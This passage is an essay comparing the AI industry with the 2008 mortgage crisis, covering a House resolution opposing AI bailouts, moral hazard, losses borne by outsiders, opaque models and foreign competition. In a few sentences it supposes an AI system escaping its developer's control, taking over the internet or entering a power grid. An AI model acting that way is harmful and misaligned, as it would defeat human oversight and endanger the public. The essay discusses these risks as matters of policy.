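On 29 October 2026, thirteen House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution against an AI bailout. Casar (2026) compares the AI boom with the housing bubble and makes the moral hazard argument that propping up finance in 2008, without serious accountability or reform, "creates incentives for excessive risk-taking". The resolution opposes emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, injections of capital and debt guarantees for insolvent AI companies or for financial firms that lent to them. It calls for the companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy and for executives who took excessive risks to return their gains, including survival bunkers.

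The idea has support across party lines. Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urged Republicans to embrace it. The Future of Life Institute also endorsed the resolution.

It is much less clear whether AI companies are counting on a rescue. In the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026), Casar says the industry's billionaires "expect taxpayers to bail them out". Ramzanali says more cautiously that companies have started suggesting the idea. A company may suggest a bailout without relying on one, and AI developers might have built just as fast if they had expected to lose everything in a failure. It is also uncertain whether the bankers of 2005 were counting on a rescue, or would have acted differently without one.

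*'Let Them Fail'* (Manríquez, 2026) explains that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 already bars the Federal Reserve from using its emergency lending power to save a single failing firm. The Fed can still set up a broad program for many firms, as it did in 2020, with the Treasury secretary's approval and no vote in Congress. An AI company that fails alone therefore has little hope of this kind of help, but its chances improve if its lenders and rivals are failing too. Farhi and Tirole's model of collective moral hazard predicts that firms in this position will all take the same risks.

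The resolution would do little to change that. It is not binding, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar wants a vote on a new version, though, and Waters is likely to chair the House committee that oversees finance. A legislator can sincerely oppose a bailout during a boom and still vote for one when the banks are about to close. Limits on borrowing before a crash would be more convincing, because they would reduce the damage that makes a rescue tempting.

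### Competition, losses to outsiders and opaque products

Banks and AI developers face much the same competitive pressure. A bank that tightened its terms alone lost customers, and so would an AI developer that stopped alone. But a few AI companies can agree on limits more easily than hundreds of mortgage lenders could. New lenders could enter the market cheaply, whereas Thomas writes that only a handful of models on sale have used the 10^26 computing operations he proposes as a threshold for membership.

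In both industries, much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $500 billion can release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The average cost to the world is $100 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own average cost is at most $5 billion, and any profit above that makes the release worthwhile for the company. Mortgage brokers had even less reason for care, because they lost nothing when a borrower defaulted. The industries differ in that executives could keep their bonuses after the mortgage crash, whereas the worst AI disasters would kill AI developers along with everyone else. This gives developers a personal reason to avoid extinction, but a much weaker one to avoid lesser disasters that they would survive.

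Both products are also hard for outsiders to understand. Paech (2026), in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, says the trouble usually starts with an information gap between firms and regulators. Before 2008, regulators could see almost nothing of about $60 trillion in bank-like business. Paech proposes requiring firms to report information before a crisis, similar to the reporting governments later required for derivatives.

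Disclosure would help with AI too, but less, which makes AI the more worrying case on this point. Banks could find out what was in a pool of mortgages by opening the files, and they paid Clayton Holdings to do so. AI developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. A reporting law can require a company to disclose when a training run starts, what went wrong in testing or who lent the money for a data center, but it can't make the company disclose what it doesn't know.

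### How AI developers differ from the banks

**AI developers' warnings are public, repeated and about their own product.** Prince and Mozilo warned in private, while Amodei and Altman have said publicly that what they are building could do catastrophic harm. This makes the precedent less worrying, because customers, investors and legislators can act on a warning they have heard. Public warnings also leave governments with less excuse for doing nothing. But the improvement is limited, since a public warning can also advertise the product.

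Anthropic and OpenAI have each delayed some training, while Citigroup and Countrywide kept lending. This difference also makes the precedent less worrying, but only slightly, because the delays were short and outsiders could verify little of what happened.

**The gravest AI harms might not be reversible.** People could count the losses of 2008 afterwards, though they disagreed about the total. Ramzanali puts them at 10 million homes and nearly 9 million jobs. The House resolution cites an estimate of as much as $30.2 trillion in lost wealth, or $149,000 for each working-age adult. The $17 trillion figure measures only the fall in household wealth up to early 2009. Money could not restore every lost home or career, but the economy recovered, and Congress was able to study the crash and change the law.

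A permanent loss of control over AI would leave nobody able to do that. This difference makes the precedent much more worrying, but it applies only to the worst cases. Amodei estimates that the takeover of the internet he fears could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but a smaller one than 2008, and the world could recover from it.

Banks already had regulators with the power to restrain them, so Prince was speaking to officials who could have acted immediately. AI developers are asking for regulatory powers that mostly don't exist, although the Commerce Department did use export controls to force a model off the market. This makes the developers' requests more reasonable than his, since they can turn only to Congress. It also makes the danger greater, because a new agency would need staff, expertise and years of practice, and even experienced bank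 supervisors were too slow.

Paech adds that financial supervisors could at least agree after 2008 that they wanted stability. Governments disagree about what they want from digital regulation, which has to balance privacy, competition, free speech and innovation. They should disagree less about catastrophic risks, since no government wants an AI controlled by outsiders to get into its power grid.

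**Some rivals are in other countries.** The American government could have regulated every lender that made subprime loans to Americans, but it cannot regulate a Chinese laboratory. Thomas thinks the government could keep untested foreign models off American cloud services and require companies that use downloadable models to choose from an approved list. A determined individual could still get untested models, and the rules would not slow research abroad. Foreign competition therefore makes the precedent more worrying, because even a rule that binds every American developer may not restrain the technology.

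The contrast with finance is only partial, since banks also operated across borders, where national supervisors could not follow them. But a foreign bank that ignored American standards did not make American mortgages riskier, while a foreign AI system that escaped its developer's control could do damage anywhere.

### The case that the comparison is unfair

A defender of the AI companies could point out that the large mortgage lenders mainly asked for weaker rules in public, while Anthropic has supported state safety laws and asked Congress to create a power to block Anthropic's own models. On this view, comparing Anthropic's record with Countrywide's ignores most of what distinguishes a company that wants regulation from one that does not. OpenAI's record is weaker, and judging all AI developers together is unfair to the more careful ones.

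Anyone who uses 2008 as the precedent also assumes that the AI boom will end badly. People remember Prince because a crash followed. Firms that warned of disasters that never came are much harder to find, and people rarely write about their hypocrisy. AI may also bring cures and other benefits far greater than anything a piggyback mortgage offered, so there is more to lose by stopping.

This case is a strong answer to the charge that Amodei is merely repeating what bankers said, but it is a weaker reason to trust the companies, because several of them diluted their promises to stop.

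### The case that the comparison is too kind

The same facts can count against the developers. Most people in the mortgage business seem not to have expected a crash, since securitisation staff were buying second homes in 2005. Some were careless, but few thought they were helping to cause a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk that AI could kill everyone above 10%, yet he and his colleagues continue to work there. If a mortgage banker had told Congress in 2005 that his loans had a one-in-ten chance of wrecking the economy, and had then doubled his lending, few people would have given him credit for the warning.

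On this view, sincerity makes the developers' conduct harder to defend. A company that exaggerates a danger to sell its product or hurt its rivals is dishonest but may do little harm, whereas one that believes its own warnings is knowingly risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. The industry also has weaker regulators than the banks had, and no one could repair the worst outcome.

The developers' best answer is that the danger would be greater if they left the field to less careful rivals. Even if that is true of one company, the danger might not be greater if all the careful companies left together, because each one that stays gives the others a reason to hurry.
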